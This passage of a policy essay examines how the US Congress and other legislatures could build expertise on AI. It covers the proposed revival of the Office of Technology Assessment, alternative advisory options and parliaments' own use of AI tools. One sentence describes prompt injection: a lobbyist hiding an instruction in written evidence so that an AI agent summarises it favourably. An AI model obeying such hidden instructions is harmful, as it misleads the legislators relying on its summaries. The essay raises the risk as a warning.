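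Several of these provisions respond to complaints about OTA. Members had found it too slow, so the new office would have the two-week deadline. In two weeks, analysts can do little more than pass on what they already know. The 2023 text allowed for this by basing quick answers on "existing research and staff expertise". Those answers would therefore depend on the office's earlier, slower assessments.

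Some Republicans had thought OTA was biased. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) put the appearance of bias, and the need for political support, first among the challenges of rebuilding such an office. Under the 2023 bill, the office would have the jointly chosen board and would accept equal numbers of requests from each party as far as practicable. This rule could backfire if one party made far fewer requests. If Democrats made 40 requests and Republicans made 10, strict equality would mean accepting ten from each party and rejecting 30 from Democrats.

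Critics also said that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere, and today they can point to the GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The bill would require the office to coordinate with both. The Federation argues that the GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and that the Research Service has to cover every subject before Congress. This overstates how much they differ from the proposed office, because the GAO's science team also assesses new technologies. An outside review for Congress in 2019 by the National Academy of Public Administration is better evidence of a gap. According to testimony by Takano (2024), the Academy found too little support in four areas: consultation, contacts with experts, short- and medium-term reports, and early warning of new developments. It recommended both strengthening the two existing bodies and creating an advisory office, but Congress did only the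 first.

The 2026 bill does not specify funding. Takano and his allies most recently asked for $6 million a year, Will reported. OTA's last budget of $21.9 million would be worth more than $40 million today, so with $6 million the new office would start with less than a sixth of OTA's resources. The office already exists in law, so it mainly lacks money.

The politics are not promising either. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 52 sponsors for that year's version, 51 of them Democrats, and records that it died in committee. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, counted only 31 co-sponsors for the 2022 version and 11 for the 2023 House version, all Democrats. A 2023 Senate bill had a Republican sponsor, Thom Tillis, according to *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and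 Knowledge*, from Sen. Ben Ray Luján's office. When the latest bill appeared, Congress had about two months left to pass it. If it fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027.

Supporters of reviving OTA came closest in 2019, when House appropriators approved some initial money, but the final spending law left it out. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributed this largely to the findings of the National Academy's review. In an article republished by Rep. Sean Casten's office (2019), one of the reviewers explained that Congress's long failure to agree on a revival had influenced the recommendations. The reasoning was circular: the reviewers hesitated to recommend a revival partly because Congress had not agreed on one, and Congress then used their review as a reason to refuse. Casten questioned whether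 the reviewers should have considered the politics at all.

### Would members use it?

On the day Takano introduced the bill, the Federation of American Scientists published a warning to its supporters. In *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman argued that OTA had closed because too few members ever used it. She used a test from the policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and their colleagues, who found that advice affects decisions only if people think it credible, legitimate and relevant to their problem. She thought OTA had earned credibility and legitimacy but never became relevant enough.

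OTA took most of a decade to earn trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the Republican vice-chair had left the board, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then gave up its role in hiring and in choosing advisory panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused.

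Goldman's explanation of OTA's closure is too simple. Committees were still requesting studies in 1995, and most of the House voted to keep the office. OTA was designed to work mainly for committees, which partly explains why ordinary members seldom used it. Her argument better fits Denmark and Flanders, where members had visibly lost interest before the assessment offices there closed. It is still a useful warning, because a trusted office can lose its funding if few members would miss it.

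Letting any member ask a question should increase demand, and the office would have to meet it. If each of the 535 members asked one question a year, about ten would arrive every week, and with a two-week deadline about twenty would be open at any time. At $200,000 a year per employee, a rough guess that includes overheads, $6 million would pay for 30 people. They could probably answer the questions, but would have much less time for the longer assessments that make quick answers possible. If the answers came late, the office would repeat OTA's problem on a smaller budget.

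### Other ways to build capacity

A new office is only one option. The table compares six others, some of which Congress or a European parliament already uses.

| Option | Working example | Known cost or size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Legislative consultancy of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Not known | Technology companies compete for the same people |
| Fellowships | TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices | Not known | Fellows leave and take their knowledge with them |
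| Standing digital committee | Dutch House of Representatives | Four members at one debate in 2023 | Other committees may leave the subject to it |
| Short, updated briefings | POSTnotes in the UK | Four pages each | They contain only what researchers can find out |
| Government test results | UK AI Security Institute | £100 million in initial funding | Access depends on companies and ministers |
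| Team inside an audit agency | GAO's science team | More than 100 staff | No board from both parties to choose subjects |

Specialist staff are most useful when members are drafting or amending a text, because they can be present. In 2024, Brazil's consultancy published a report on how the country might regulate AI, with lessons from other countries. The Senate passed a general AI bill that December, and in May 2025 the Chamber set up a special committee that was expected to focus on the bill. The Chamber therefore had its own analysis before the committee began work, though nobody has shown that the analysis changed the bill.

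Fellowships are a quicker way to bring in people who have worked with the technology. They suit a fast-moving field, since a fellow who left a laboratory last month knows things that a permanent official may not. But the fellow may also hope to return to that laboratory, which could create a conflict of interest. The proposed Congressional Office of Technology would run a similar risk with staff on leave from industry, so it would need strict rules on such conflicts.

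Australia's Senate set up a temporary committee on AI in March 2024. It held six public hearings and reported in November with proposals for a law on high-risk uses. That is quick for a parliamentary inquiry, but a committee that closes after reporting can't follow what happens next. Australia's public accounts committee later recommended a parliamentary committee dedicated to overseeing AI.

Briefings are cheap to produce, and an office can revise them. POST updated its note on mitochondrial donation after 19 months, which was soon enough for a medical technique still awaiting approval. A note on AI agents would need revision far more often. Austria's parliament commissioned an AI monitoring report from the Academy of Sciences, which delivered it in November 2024 and warned of personalised fraud and modified malicious code. Regular monitoring suits AI better than a single large study, provided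 there is funding for each new edition.

None of these options gives a legislature the facts that only developers have, but government testers can obtain some of them. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, examines advanced models, sometimes before their release, and publishes some of the results. It is one of the few bodies that can independently check a company's statements about a model. But developers give it access by agreement, and it answers to ministers, who may not want Parliament to see a result that reflects badly on their policy. A committee could ask for confidential briefings on what the institute does not publish. In the United States, a House bill of August 2026 would authorise the national standards institute to carry out certain AI assessments, but it was still in committee (ourcongress.app, *H.R. 10180*, 2026).

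In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, published two draft bills that combine several of these options. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would give the GAO's science team a basis in law for ten years and $13.4 million a year. The team would write short memos as well as assessments, and at the start of each new Congress it would tell members which subjects it could study for them. Telling them this is a simple way to create the demand that Goldman thinks OTA lacked.

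The other draft, the Commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a congressional science adviser, whom the leaders of the two houses would choose from six candidates at the GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The adviser would help committees hire specialists and could lend them staff. Federal agencies would have to give the adviser any information requested unless a law prohibited it. This might include unpublished test results, although trade secret laws could prevent agencies from sharing the most interesting ones. The adviser would also arrange monthly briefings with input from technology executives, who already have many opportunities to speak to Congress.

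The Commission was still looking for sponsors when it published the FUTURES draft. The draft looks easier to pass than Takano's bill because it builds on a team that Congress already pays for and specifies a sum. But it would not give the team a bipartisan board of members of Congress, so fewer members would have a personal reason to use the team's work or defend its budget.

### Parliaments that use AI themselves

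Members and their staff can now also ask an AI system to explain a bill. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) reported preliminary survey data showing that 88 per cent of parliaments used AI. The final survey covered 118 chambers in 89 countries, fewer than half of the world's parliamentary chambers, according to Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*. The true share may be lower, because the chambers most interested in digital tools were probably the most likely to reply. The figure also counts a parliament that transcribes speeches with AI the same as one whose members use it to draft amendments.

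Officials from 23 parliaments met in Rome in May 2026 and told the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) that much of the AI use in their parliaments was informal and undeclared. Some members bought AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract that protected the data. Only a few parliaments had created posts for AI specialists. The officials saw a lack of skills as a bigger obstacle than a lack of money, which supports the case for training and hiring over buying more software.

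A member of parliament can use a chatbot every day without learning how its developer trained it, what tests it failed or how the company would respond to a new rule. A good summary of a bill on AI may even hide this lack of knowledge, because a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell what the summary left out. A company also has a conflict of interest when a legislature relies on its product for advice about regulating it. Nobody has shown that chatbots favour their makers in such advice, but a parliament would need independent experts to find out.

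Legislatures do learn some things about AI by using it. One parliament at the Rome meeting had lost a model two weeks earlier when the supplier switched it off, and its staff had to find and test a replacement at short notice. Its members probably understand dependence on suppliers better now. The officials also discussed the danger of instructions hidden in a text that an AI agent reads. For example, a lobbyist could send a committee written evidence containing a hidden instruction to summarise it favourably.

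Heavy use of AI might weaken a parliament's own expertise over time. Junior officials have traditionally learned procedure by doing routine work that AI now does, and the officials in Rome worried about how their successors would learn it. The IPU's final report recommends written rules on what AI may be used for and human review of what it produces, which works only if the reviewer knows enough to spot mistakes.

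### Two sceptical arguments

Some sceptics think a country should employ its experts at regulators and leave legislators to set broad aims. A regulator works on a subject all year, can demand documents from companies and can hire more specialists than any parliamentary office. Much of the detail in the EU's AI Act depends on technical standards that members of the European Parliament could not have written. On this view, $6 million would do more good at an agency that tests AI models than at a parliamentary office that studies the results.

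The argument for leaving technical detail to a regulator is strong, but the legislature still has to decide what powers the regulator gets and check how it uses them. In the 1960s, committees of Congress judged research programmes largely on the evidence of officials who would spend the money. Charles Mosher, a Republican who helped to found OTA, said this left Congress "outmanned and outgunned". OPECST's 1999 bioethics review revealed how weakly the French state supervised fertility clinics. A regulator may be slow to publicise a weakness like this of its own. Legislators therefore need enough expertise to question a regulator, which takes far fewer people than regulating does.

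Other sceptics hold that legislatures lack agreement, and that more knowledge would not help. Congress's record supports them. It has the GAO's science team and the Congressional Research Service, yet in October 2026 the Federation was still asking when Congress would step in on AI. The European Parliament's assessment office is much smaller, but the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the Parliament starts from a draft written by the European Commission. Still, the opposition of France, Germany and Italy to binding rules for general-purpose models seems to have come more from hopes for their own companies than from ignorance.

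Denmark's experience supports the same view. Its parliament has had no publicly funded assessment office since 2012, and the IPU's entry for the country lists no official parliamentary report on AI. But in June 2024 the parties reached a preliminary agreement not to use deepfakes to imitate politicians without their consent. They needed little advice, because each party understood election campaigns and could be harmed by deepfakes.

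Legislators can agree on how to regulate a technology and still make mistakes because they don't understand it well enough. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots passed by a large majority, but its definition of a smart robot soon became outdated because it required a physical body. Someone who followed the field might not have predicted chatbots, but could have asked why the definition required a body.
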